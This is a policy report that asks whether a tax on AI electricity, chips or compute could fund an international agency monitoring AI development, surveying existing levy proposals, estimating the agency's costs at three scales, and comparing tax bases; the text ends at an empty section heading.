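# Whether a tax on AI's electricity or compute could pay for international monitoring of AI development

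## The proposal and the background it needs

An AI levy is a tax on the electricity, chips or computing time that artificial intelligence uses, or on the output that AI companies sell. American legislators proposed several in 2026, nearly all to pay for domestic needs such as jobs and health care. Campaigners, researchers and, more recently, AI companies have called for an international body that would monitor the development of advanced AI and, in some versions, limit it. There is very little published work on whether a levy could pay for such a body.

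The proposal comes up because people who want an international body rarely say who would pay for it. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, asks for an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency would approve large training runs and new deployments. PauseAI lists many ways to catch unapproved runs, including chip tracking, energy monitoring, and inspections of data centers and chip factories, but does not say who would pay for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has published a fuller draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes an article on funding. Under the draft, a coalition of states would locate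 existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and check what the chips are doing. In May 2026, OpenAI backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

International monitoring of AI development costs money every year. Curl (2024) reviewed the budgets of twenty international organizations in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*. Curl argues that proposals for an AI body often neglect funding, even though some call for a total budget of more than $100 billion.

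AI's physical inputs, on the other hand, are large and fairly easy to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists the properties that make computing hardware useful to inspectors. It is physical, so they can monitor it more easily than data or algorithms. Suppliers can withhold it, its capacity is measurable, and only a few companies have enough of it to build the most advanced systems. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030, about as much as Japan consumes. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) cites these estimates in arguing for governing AI on the model of carbon trading. Tax collectors and inspectors both want a quantity they can confirm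 from meters or records, at a site they can visit.

### Compute, chips and electricity

Compute is the computing work that trains and runs AI systems, or the hardware that does it. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Both run on AI chips, which are processors designed mainly for the arithmetic that AI needs, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Thousands of these chips work together in a data center, which supplies power, cooling and network connections.

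Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. One of PauseAI's criteria for a system that needs control is a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour, and utilities bill by the kilowatt-hour or megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours). These units can be converted into each other if the chip's speed and power use are known. For example, a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, would perform about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about seven million chip-hours and a little under 10,000 megawatt-hours. A tax on any one of these quantities is therefore in effect a tax on the others, though the conversion rates change with each new generation of chips.

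Taxes of this sort are loosely called "compute taxes." In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) describes a compute tax as a tax on computer processing capabilities and quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who told the Wall Street Journal that half a year earlier the idea had come up only "in very select circles."

### Excise taxes, earmarking and assessed contributions

An excise tax falls on one particular good or activity, such as tobacco, gambling or carbon emissions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) separates the choices that go into designing one. The tax base is what the tax applies to. The rate is either a fixed amount per unit or a percentage of value. The taxpayer legally owes the money, and the remitter hands it to the government. They are often but not always the same party. Incidence is a separate matter and describes who ends up poorer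 once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted.

Suppose a legislature charges data centers $1 per megawatt-hour. A site with a constant load of 25 megawatts uses 219,000 megawatt-hours in a year and owes $219,000. The operator pays the tax, but if it raises its prices to AI companies and they raise theirs, chatbot users bear part of the tax.

Tax revenue normally goes into a government's general funds. Earmarking binds it by law to one use. American fuel taxes, for example, go toward the Highway Trust Fund, the main source of federal road money. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* gives the British television fee, which supports the BBC, as another example. According to Faivre and Cen, an earmark keeps a legislature from spending the money on something unrelated, but also makes it hard to move the money when needs change. A levy for monitoring almost certainly needs an earmark, because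 the monitors would otherwise compete each year with every other claim on the budget.

International organizations get most of their money from governments, through either assessed or voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory dues, which members divide by an agreed formula. Curl gives two examples where the formula is based on what each member gains from the organization. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, charges by the tonnage of a country's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization charges by a country's share of trade. Donors can withdraw voluntary contributions at any time. These contributions make up over 75 percent of the World Health Organization's annual budget, and critics say the organization focuses more on pleasing donors than on protecting health.

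Governments pay assessed contributions from their national treasuries and can raise the money however they like, so a government could tax the data centers in its territory and pay its dues from the proceeds. A more radical version would have companies pay the international body directly. Those payments could also count as a tax under the standard definition, which Faivre and Cen take from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, because it covers compulsory payments to a government "or to a supranational authority." The definition also requires that the payments be "unrequited," meaning that the payer gets nothing specific in return, which distinguishes a tax from a fee for a service.

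### What an AI tax can be for

An AI tax can raise money, discourage an activity, or compensate the people that activity harms. One tax can serve more than one of these purposes, but the purpose affects what to tax and how heavily.

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou explained how a tax can discourage harm. A factory that fills the air with smoke harms its neighbors, but the price of its goods doesn't reflect that harm, so it produces too much. Economists call such a harm an externality. A tax equal to the extra harm done by each additional unit makes the factory pay for it. Faivre and Cen expect three responses to such a tax on AI's electricity. A developer might use less, for instance by designing models that give shorter answers. It might switch parts of its system to more efficient algorithms. Or it might raise its prices, which would lead customers to buy less. The tax scholar Reuven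 Avi-Yonah discusses AI taxation in similar terms in Marquette University's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025), as an example of the "regulatory role of taxation."

Compensation, which Faivre and Cen treat as part of redistribution, is meant for people who bear AI's costs without sharing in its profits, such as residents near data centers who pay higher utility bills, or writers and artists whose work was used as training data. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a levy of this kind. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, companies that market or operate AI models in Europe, foreign companies included, would pay a share of revenue into a central European fund for new content and the cultural sector. Unlike most AI tax proposals, Mensch's plan would pool the money above the national level.

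Discouraging an activity conflicts with raising steady revenue from it. Revenue is the tax rate multiplied by the use that remains after people react to the tax. In a hypothetical case, a tax of $10 per megawatt-hour that leaves 100 terawatt-hours of use raises $1 billion. A tax of $50 that cuts use to 20 terawatt-hours raises the same amount from one-fifth of the activity. For a monitoring levy, the treaty itself may also shrink the tax base. If governments agree to stop large training runs, the electricity and chip-hours those runs used would no longer be taxed, just when inspectors have the most to check. Inference would probably continue and still bring in revenue, but a budget that depends on new training would be fragile.

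### The case for taxing AI to fund oversight

Faivre and Cen treat oversight as a separate purpose of taxation, alongside correcting harm and redistributing gains, whereas public finance textbooks would class it under raising revenue. Faivre and Cen's argument for oversight as a purpose is the closest the academic literature comes to a case for a monitoring levy.

The proposal starts from the premise that existing AI laws assume governments can enforce them but don't fund the staff to do it. California has passed transparency and safety rules for the most advanced models, and Colorado, Illinois and other states have their own requirements. Enforcing such laws takes people who can monitor compliance, investigate violations and keep up as models change, and governments struggle to compete with private companies to hire them.

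For the 2026 fiscal year, the US Congress appropriated at least $55 million for AI research initiatives at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on testing advanced models. NIST asked for $73 million for 2027. Faivre and Cen see these figures as a sign that the work needs funding and that annual appropriations are a weak source of it, because they can shrink when political priorities change. A tax on the AI sector would bring in money every year from the activity that makes the work necessary.

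Faivre and Cen argue that companies could pay for part of their own oversight. A firm can finance its own compliance program, but no single company will fully fund the shared resources that all of them need, such as common standards, incident reporting, evaluation tools and independent auditors. As a precedent, they cite the Food and Drug Administration, which pays for tobacco regulation partly with fees charged to manufacturers. They concede that a user fee differs in law from a general tax, and use the example only to show that an industry can help finance its own supervision.

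A tax that funds oversight can be based on any measure of the scale of activity that needs monitoring, whereas a corrective tax has to track the harm it targets. Faivre and Cen mention the compute used in frontier training runs as one candidate. The oversight tax's rate need not match any estimate of damage, and they would keep it as low as the funding goal permits to limit market distortion. They lean toward user fees or taxes on unusually high profits, but also list an excise on data center electricity as an option because it covers both training and inference, including work that companies do on their own machines.

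They also think a tax is easier to set up than a new regulator, because companies already file tax returns and tax authorities audit them. In the United States, Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster.

Faivre and Cen also identify several dangers. Companies may move their computing to places without the tax, lobby until it is full of loopholes, or come to regard payment as permission to carry on. Higher costs could also slow innovation. Faivre and Cen conclude that these dangers call for careful design but do not rule out the tax.

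Their argument concerns national oversight, and only part of it applies to an international body. The point about shared facilities becomes stronger, since a single government has the same reason as a single company to let others pay for inspections that benefit everyone. The tobacco precedent is less relevant, because there one legislature authorizes the fee, supervises the agency and can adjust either, whereas under an international levy national parliaments would impose the tax and a separate organization would spend it. In the United States, reconciliation might let a simple majority pass the tax, but it would not help with a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

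### Who has proposed what

The proposal closest in form to an electricity levy comes from Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, an op-ed published in TIME in May, Warren (2026) called for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. The tax would fall mainly on companies that can afford it, and larger data centers would pay more. Warren did not give a rate or say whether larger data centers would pay a higher price per unit of energy or the same price on more units. The tax would cover all data center energy, whether used for AI or other computing. It would be part of a broader overhaul of the tax code, along with a wealth tax and a stronger minimum tax on large corporations. Warren listed universal health care, free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee, and better unemployment insurance as uses for the revenue from the overhaul.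 Warren also mentioned the need to regulate AI and guard against its worst harms, such as cyberattacks, but assigned no revenue to this.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further and introduced a bill on August 6 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would tax the use of AI tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). An interview on TaxProf Blog explains that if the tax were based on tokens alone, a company could escape it by changing what it counts as a token. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company that deploys the model would pay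 if it uses the model to cut workforce costs.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. It would create jobs in fields such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, through grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools. The tax rate would start low and rise with unemployment, so the program would grow as the need for jobs grows. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said that if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong, the tax will raise little. That is sensible for a jobs program, but a monitoring agency would need steady revenue, because it would have to pay its inspectors whether or not AI puts anyone out of work.

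Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed another excise tax in August 2026, on the gross receipts of new data centers. He would also withdraw a tax incentive they receive. Wyden aims to secure resources for workers displaced by AI, according to Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). Virginia has already approved a tax tied to data center electricity use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists 34 options for local, state or federal government in the United States, including data center electricity taxes, cloud computing taxes, chip tariffs and public ownership.

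The one prominent suggestion to tax AI for an international purpose concerns the climate. In July 2025 Laurence Tubiana, a former French diplomat who helped craft the Paris climate agreement, urged governments to consider taxing AI and cryptocurrencies to help pay for the climate crisis. Tubiana co-leads the Global Solidarity Levies Task Force, which looks for new climate funding from polluting activities such as aviation and fossil fuel extraction. In the report reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *Tax on AI and crypto could fund climate action*, Tubiana was certain that cryptocurrency should be taxed but said only that levies on AI should be considered, and proposed no base or rate for them.

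It is useful for a monitoring levy because it is modelled on solidarity levies, which CETEx defines as taxes that countries coordinate internationally, collect nationally and earmark for global public goods. Willing countries can begin without waiting for the rest, as France did in 2006 with a levy on airline tickets for global health. International monitoring of AI would fit the definition of a global public good about as well as vaccines do.

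Mark Gongloff, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, liked Tubiana's idea but doubted that it would work. He cites Robert Bikel of Pepperdine University, who says companies will absorb a low tax as a cost of business and move their data centers elsewhere to avoid a high one. A universal levy would solve this, but Gongloff saw little hope of bringing in the United States and China. A low rate is a problem for a climate tax, which has to change behavior, but much less of one for a levy meant to pay inspectors, because it still raises money when companies absorb it.

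### Proposals that come near an international monitoring levy

There appears to be no published plan to tax AI's electricity or compute and send the revenue to an international monitoring body. A few plans come close, but each lacks a different part of this proposal.

*The Intelligence Dividend*, a post by Valenti on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on data centers with more than 25 megawatts of AI chips. Valenti puts the fee at about half a cent per GPU-hour. At $3 to $4 per megawatt-hour, the two figures agree if each chip accounts for 1.25 to 1.7 kilowatts, which is realistic for current hardware with cooling included. Valenti considers the fee too small to matter to any business model. It is the first stage of a plan that revives the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits.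 The fee would establish a fund, a public ledger and a precedent for later payments. Valenti's outline of this stage does not mention international inspectors.

Curl proposes an international body funded partly by a charge on companies, but the charge is a fee for a service. If member states required leading AI companies to undergo audits by the organization, some 45 companies paying about $200,000 each would bring in roughly $10 million a year, which would supplement members' dues. A report of the United Nations Secretary-General to the General Assembly sets out "innovative voluntary financing options", rather than taxes, for helping countries build up AI skills and infrastructure. One option is a Global Fund for AI, which would not pay for monitoring. Its initial target is $1 billion to $3 billion, and according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing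 options for AI capacity building*, governments and philanthropies would supply its core funding.

The closest match on the institutional side is *An IAEA for AI* (cknoll, 2026), an open letter of June 2026 to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who had written on self-improving AI for the Anthropic Institute. It proposes an International AI Verification Agency with its own statute, so that no member of the Security Council could veto its work. The agency would first commission the verification method it would later apply. Chips would attest that a training run above some threshold had taken place, without revealing the model or its data.

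cknoll's letter proposes that AI developers provide the money. Anthropic would put about $1 billion in escrow until a set number of others had joined. After that, companies would have to contribute to be recognized as legitimate frontier developers. This would resemble a levy if governments or customers refused to deal with unrecognized companies, but cknoll specifies no tax base, rate or annual sum. cknoll is also too confident that broad participation would make it impossible for one donor to dominate. If Anthropic gave $1 billion and ten other companies gave $10 million each, Anthropic would still have supplied over 90 percent of the budget. Basing contributions on each company's use of compute would spread the burden better, which is an argument for a tax.

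cknoll thinks money is easier to find than legitimacy, since a billion dollars is "a rounding error" at the market's current scale. That may be true of a founding gift, but inspection is a yearly expense. How long a billion dollars would last depends on how many sites the inspectors have to visit and what they have to check at each one.

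## Estimating what international monitoring would cost

The cost of monitoring depends mostly on what governments ask the monitors to do. An office that publishes reports on AI development needs a few dozen experts, while an agency that posts its own people in hundreds of data centers needs thousands of staff and could cost fifty times as much.

### What a monitoring body would do

The cheapest task is to publish assessments of what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. This takes scientists, editors and money for meetings, but hardly any equipment if the scientists work from published research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this kind of work on about $10 million a year, and volunteers write its reports. Curl doubts that an AI body could rely on volunteers. The IPCC reports every five to seven years, but AI reports would need updating more often,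 so the body would have to pay its experts.

Testing models firsthand costs more. The UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, has £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. The British science department then plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025).

A monitoring body could also keep a register of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a possible register. Data center operators would report which chips they own and where the chips are, and would update the entry when a chip changes hands. Scher and Thiergart think a register is feasible in under a year. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder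 to track because there are millions of them and nobody has tracked them centrally. A register needs little travel, but it needs database engineers, secure computers, and auditors who can compare factory records with shipments and declarations.

Inspectors would then have to check that the declarations are true. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors at a data center would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, confirm that the operator uses only approved chip models, check security measures, and examine records of large training runs. Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample of the chips, which would keep visits short even at very large sites. If 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time, whether the site had declared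 10,000 chips or 100,000.

Most of the cost of inspections is staff and travel. Inspectors can make fewer visits if they leave cameras and tamper-evident seals on site, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, but technicians then have to maintain the equipment and analysts have to review the recordings.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, and checking their use is the most technical of the tasks. Scher and Thiergart discuss several methods:

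- Operators could keep detailed records of the work their chips do. Monitors would repeat a small part of it in a secure data center that all parties trust, and see whether the results match.
- Operators could limit the data links between small groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' requests, but they could not work together efficiently on a large training run.
- Inspectors could review an operator's code once while measuring the chips' power use and network traffic, and afterwards watch only the measurements.
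- Manufacturers could attach a secure processor to each AI chip to report on its work or restrict it.

These methods need computer engineers and, for the repeated work, AI chips that the monitors own. Some also need years of research. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology could be used to limit data links, but they expect the secure processors to take two to five years to develop. Until then, physical access can often replace technology. Monitors would therefore spend more on inspectors and less on hardware if an agreement began soon than if it began in 2030.

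### Curl's estimates from existing organizations

Curl's review sorts its 20 organizations into six groups by function, following a scheme from the researchers Maas and Villalobos. The budgets range from the IPCC's $10 million to the $3 billion that member states spend each year on the International Space Station. Curl used each group's budgets to estimate what an AI organization with the same function would cost.

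A body that builds scientific consensus would cost about $5 million to $50 million a year. Enforcing standards and coordinating policy politically would each cost $50 million to $500 million. Managing systemic risks and responding to crises would together cost $100 million to $1 billion. Joint research and sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries would each cost $1 billion to $10 billion. A monitoring body would help build consensus by publishing assessments and help enforce standards by carrying out inspections.

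Judging by these ranges, an inspectorate probably can't run on $5 million, and monitoring alone does not explain proposals for an AI body costing as much as $100 billion. But the highest figure in the enforcement group is ten times the lowest, and the group includes both organizations that review paperwork and organizations that send people to thousands of sites. Curl calls the budgets "imperfect proxies" and points out that many companies, research organizations and governments develop AI, whereas few countries build nuclear weapons. Rules that covered only the most capable models would apply to around 40 developers. Curl also thinks politics is a larger obstacle to an enforcement body than money.

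Some of the figures are also out of date. Curl gives the UK institute's budget as £100 million, well above what DSIT now plans to give it in any single year.

### What comparable agencies spend

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million of this, and most of the rest goes to work such as nuclear safety, cancer care and agriculture. The agency lists another €51 million of verification work and equipment that would need extra money from donors. The verification budget also leaves out most of the cost of running the agency. Adding a proportional share of central administration would raise the €171.4 million to about €219 million.

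Salaries and benefits take up 74 percent of the agency's operating budget, while travel and equipment account for about 4 percent each.

The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such sites in 2023, according to the head of its safeguards department, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by these figures gives roughly €57,000 per activity, €132,000 per site and €12,000 per day on site. These averages include the cost of the laboratories, cameras and analysts that support each visit.

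Carlson and Tilemann (2026) put the number of IAEA inspectors at about 800. If all 800 traveled, each would spend fewer than 18 days a year on site, so the figure probably includes many people who work mainly at headquarters.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is smaller but in one way a better model, because its inspectors regularly enter private factories whose owners have trade secrets to protect. The OPCW (2025) approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and plans 210 industry inspections. That is €158,000 of verification spending per inspection, which overstates the cost of an inspection because the same money pays for other verification work. For 2027, the organization plans 31 more industry inspections and a little under €1 million more for verification, which suggests that each extra inspection costs about €31,000. Other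 items may have changed too, but it makes sense that extra inspections cost little once an agency has trained its staff and built its systems.

The CTBTO, the organization that prepares to enforce the nuclear test ban, does most of its monitoring remotely, using a worldwide network of sensor stations to detect explosions. By the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a 2026 budget of $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, which the organization totals as $139.3 million because it budgets at one dollar to the euro. This is about $475,000 per certified station.

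Remote monitoring still takes a lot of staff. Of the CTBTO's 325 employees, 103 work in the division that processes and analyzes the data, compared with 78 in the division that builds and maintains the stations. Another 33 prepare for on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Equipment also wears out. In 2025 the organization spent $158 million, more than its $139.3 million budget, partly because it drew $23.5 million from a fund for capital investment. An AI agency that relied on cameras and sensors would face similar replacement costs, probably sooner, because data centers change their hardware every few years.

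All these budgets show what governments have agreed to pay, which may be less than the work requires. IAEA members held the 2026 budget at its 2025 level without adjusting for inflation. In May, the G-77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries, objected that the draft 2027 budget did the same, which it counted as another 3.8 percent reduction.

### What an AI agreement would add

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require much closer monitoring than the chemical weapons or test ban treaties. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access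 to the chips. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for the chips, which should later allow fewer inspections.

National governments, rather than an international agency, would pay for part of this. Under the draft, their intelligence and law enforcement agencies would do much of the searching for existing chips, using supply chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption and whistleblowers. The United States and China, which would lead the coalition, would bear most of that cost.

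The limit of 16 chips greatly affects the agency's own budget because it would cover universities and small companies as well as large ones. Tens of thousands of data centers exist, though probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to reduce the number of inspected sites. Owners could move their chips into a few large facilities and keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Monitors could also exempt sites that cannot support a large training run, but Scher and Thiergart warn that this exemption may not last because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. They also assume that the monitors' opponents would be governments willing to spend billions of dollars, which calls for more thorough checks than ordinary regulation of companies.

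*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) provides the most direct published comparison of costs. It roughly estimates that inspecting advanced AI chips would cost less than IAEA verification or about the same, where "about the same" can mean up to ten times as much. Based on the current IAEA verification budget, the upper limit would be €1.7 billion a year. The paper cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, a number that one analyst said had doubled in five years, and assumes that far fewer held the most advanced chips. AI companies have built a great deal since then, so the upper part of the cost range now looks more relevant than the lower part. To address such growth, the paper suggests that governments could authorize only a limited number of AI data centers.

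### Three cost cases (original estimates)

The small, medium and large cases below are this report's own estimates. Each gives an agency's yearly cost once it is running, in 2026 dollars.

All three cases include $250,000 a year for each employee's salary and benefits. If the figure of 800 inspectors covers the IAEA's whole safeguards staff, that agency spends about €160,000 per person, or $184,000 at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. An AI agency would have to pay more because it would compete with AI companies for staff. Each case also adds 30 percent to direct costs to cover administration, close to the 28 percent or so that the IAEA's central administration adds to the cost of its other programs.

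The **small agency** writes assessments and maintains a register compiled from companies' declarations, but does not inspect anything. It employs 80 people at a cost of $20 million and spends another $10 million on outside experts, model tests, data and secure computers.

**Medium: routine inspections.** The agency also visits 300 declared data centers four times a year. Each visit takes four inspectors three days, so inspectors spend 14,400 days on site a year, about as many as the IAEA's do. If each inspector can spend 80 days on site a year, the agency needs 180 inspectors. It also employs 120 analysts and technicians. Travel costs $5,000 per person per visit, and cameras, seals and sensors cost $100,000 per site each year. Training and equipment tests add $10 million.

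**The large case, continuous monitoring of chip use,** roughly follows MIRI's draft agreement. The agency monitors 20 chip factories and 1,000 data centers, the upper end of the 2023 estimates. Two inspectors are on duty day and night at all the factories and the 200 largest data centers. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, including cover for weekends and leave, so each of these 220 sites needs a resident team of ten. The other 800 data centers get four visits a year, as in the medium case. The agency also has 800 analysts and technicians. Equipment costs $1 million a year at each site with a resident team and $100,000 a year at each of the others.

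The large agency also owns 10,000 AI chips for repeating samples of companies' work. At the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips cost $310 million, or $78 million a year if they last four years. Doubling that to cover power, buildings and security gives about $160 million a year. The register costs more than in the other cases because it covers far more chips and owners. Another $100 million a year goes to training and to research on tamper-resistant hardware.

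| Yearly cost, $ million | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assessments and register | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Visiting inspectors | 0 | 45 | 120 |
| Resident inspectors | 0 | 0 | 550 |
| Analysts and technicians | 0 | 30 | 200 |
| Travel | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| Equipment at sites | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Computing to repeat companies' work | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Training, testing and research | 0 | 10 | 100 |
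| Administration (30 percent) | 9 | 51 | 463 |
| **Total** | **39** | **220** | **2,007** |

A small, medium or large agency would cost about $40 million, $220 million or $2 billion a year, respectively. The $1 billion that cknoll proposes Anthropic put in escrow would pay for the small agency for 25 years, the medium one for four and a half years, or the large one for six months.

The small and medium totals fall within Curl's ranges for assessment and enforcement. The medium agency would cost a little less than IAEA verification, which costs about $250 million at the same exchange rate, including its share of administration. The large agency would cost eight times as much as IAEA verification and four times the top of Curl's enforcement range, mainly because of its resident inspectors, who account for more than a third of its direct costs. Having one inspector on duty at each post instead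 of two would reduce the total by about $360 million.

The number of sites is the weakest assumption in the medium case. With 600 data centers instead of 300, the total would rise to about $390 million. Salaries affect the total less. If the average employee cost $400,000, the medium agency would need about $295 million.

None of the totals includes the cost of setting up the agency, the cost of national intelligence work, or the cost to companies of hosting inspectors and changing how they use their chips. A levy would need to raise more if it also had to reimburse governments or companies for these costs.

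## Choosing what to tax

A levy that has to raise between $40 million and $2 billion a year could fall on data center electricity, AI chips, computing time, tokens or the revenue of AI companies. Faivre and Cen say that officials must be able to verify a tax base from records and that it must suit the purpose of the tax. Supporters of a monitoring levy want steady money for inspectors. Some also want to discourage the largest training runs, but the tax bases that raise steady money tend to have little effect on those runs.

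### Data center electricity

Utilities already meter large data centers' electricity use for billing, and Virginia bases its new tax on the same measure. The data center's operator would normally owe the tax. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a simple electricity tax in August 2026, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or $10 per megawatt-hour, and divide the money equally among five federal funds for purposes such as conservation, housing and highways. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*), which implies about 176 terawatt-hours of taxable use.

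The bill would tax any facility with more than 1 megawatt of capacity that mainly houses equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information, whether or not it is used for AI. A data center that stores bank records or streams video would owe as much per kilowatt-hour as one that runs a chatbot. Electricity meters measure how much power enters a building, but not what the computers do with it. Even with better records, it would be hard to separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine, whose results generate data that companies later use to train AI.

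Valenti's proposed fee narrows the base by applying only to sites with more than 25 megawatts of AI chips, so owners would have to declare their chips. Faivre and Cen suggest going by a company's own marketing, so that if it sells AI products, all of its data center use could become taxable. Tax officials would then not have to judge individual workloads, but a company that also runs an email service would pay tax on that too, and might split off its AI business to avoid the charge. Taxing some ordinary computing probably does little harm at a low rate, but it weakens the argument that AI companies should pay for their own oversight.

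*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) raises a different objection, that an earlier proposal to tax data centers 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour is unfair to sites that run on clean energy. This objection matters for a climate tax, but AI inspectors have just as much to check at a solar-powered data center as at a gas-powered one.

A more serious weakness of taxing electricity is that the same amount of computation uses less of it each year. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to *AI energy use*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The chip described in the background section sustains 400 trillion operations a second on 1.4 kilowatts. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on such chips uses about 9,700 megawatt-hours, so the tax at Salinas's rate would be $97,000. After five years of 40 percent improvements, the same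 run would use about 1,800 megawatt-hours, and the tax would be $18,000. Congress would have to raise the rate to about $54 per megawatt-hour to collect $97,000 from it again.

Revenue could still grow during those five years, because companies are buying computing power faster than chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4, to account for the 40 percent annual gain in efficiency, suggests that the electricity demand of newly sold chips rises by about 80 percent a year. The cost of inspections depends mainly on sites and staff, so rising chip efficiency hardly matters to a levy that only has to pay for inspections.

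Drift matters a great deal to a levy meant to restrain training, but Salinas's rate would probably be too low to do that even before any drift. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the chips in the example would take about 690 million chip-hours and cost $1.4 billion at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The tax would be less than $10 million, or about 0.7 percent of that cost, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans.

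### AI chips

A chip tax applies earlier, when a manufacturer sells the chips or they cross a border. Ramzanali lists data center operators, importers and exporters as the likely payers. Manufacturers and customs offices already record the sales, and outsiders can make reasonable estimates of them from public information. *AI chips* describes the sales database that Epoch AI maintains from financial reports and company disclosures.

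In November 2025, the United States was already imposing a 15 percent fee on sales of certain AI chips to China, according to O'Neil (2025) in *Taxing AI to serve public good*. O'Neil, a managing director at the Rockefeller Foundation, notes that the fee is technically an export control but thinks it shows how a tax on AI's inputs could work. On its own, it would be a poor model for a monitoring levy, because an export fee does not reach chips that stay in the country and its revenue disappears if the government bans the sales.

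A tax on chip sales would target AI more precisely than a tax on electricity, although scientists also use these chips for simulations. But buyers would pay the same tax whether they trained a frontier model or answered customer service questions, and they would pay it only once. A 1 percent tax on a $31,000 H100 would be $310, or less than one cent per hour over four years of constant use.

A sales tax would miss the millions of chips that companies already own, and its revenue would depend on new purchases, which a treaty might well slow. Its revenue per unit of computing power would also fall even faster than that of an electricity levy. *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If this continued for five years, a tax set as a percentage of the price would collect about one-seventh as much per unit of computing power as it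 would today.

Governments could instead charge a yearly fee for each chip, much as they charge for registering a car. This would cover existing chips and make revenue steadier. It would need a chip register, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists among the ways to make compute more visible to governments. Monitors need owners to declare every chip, but the fee would give owners a reason to leave some out. It should therefore be small compared with the penalty for hiding a chip.

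### Chip-hours and FLOP

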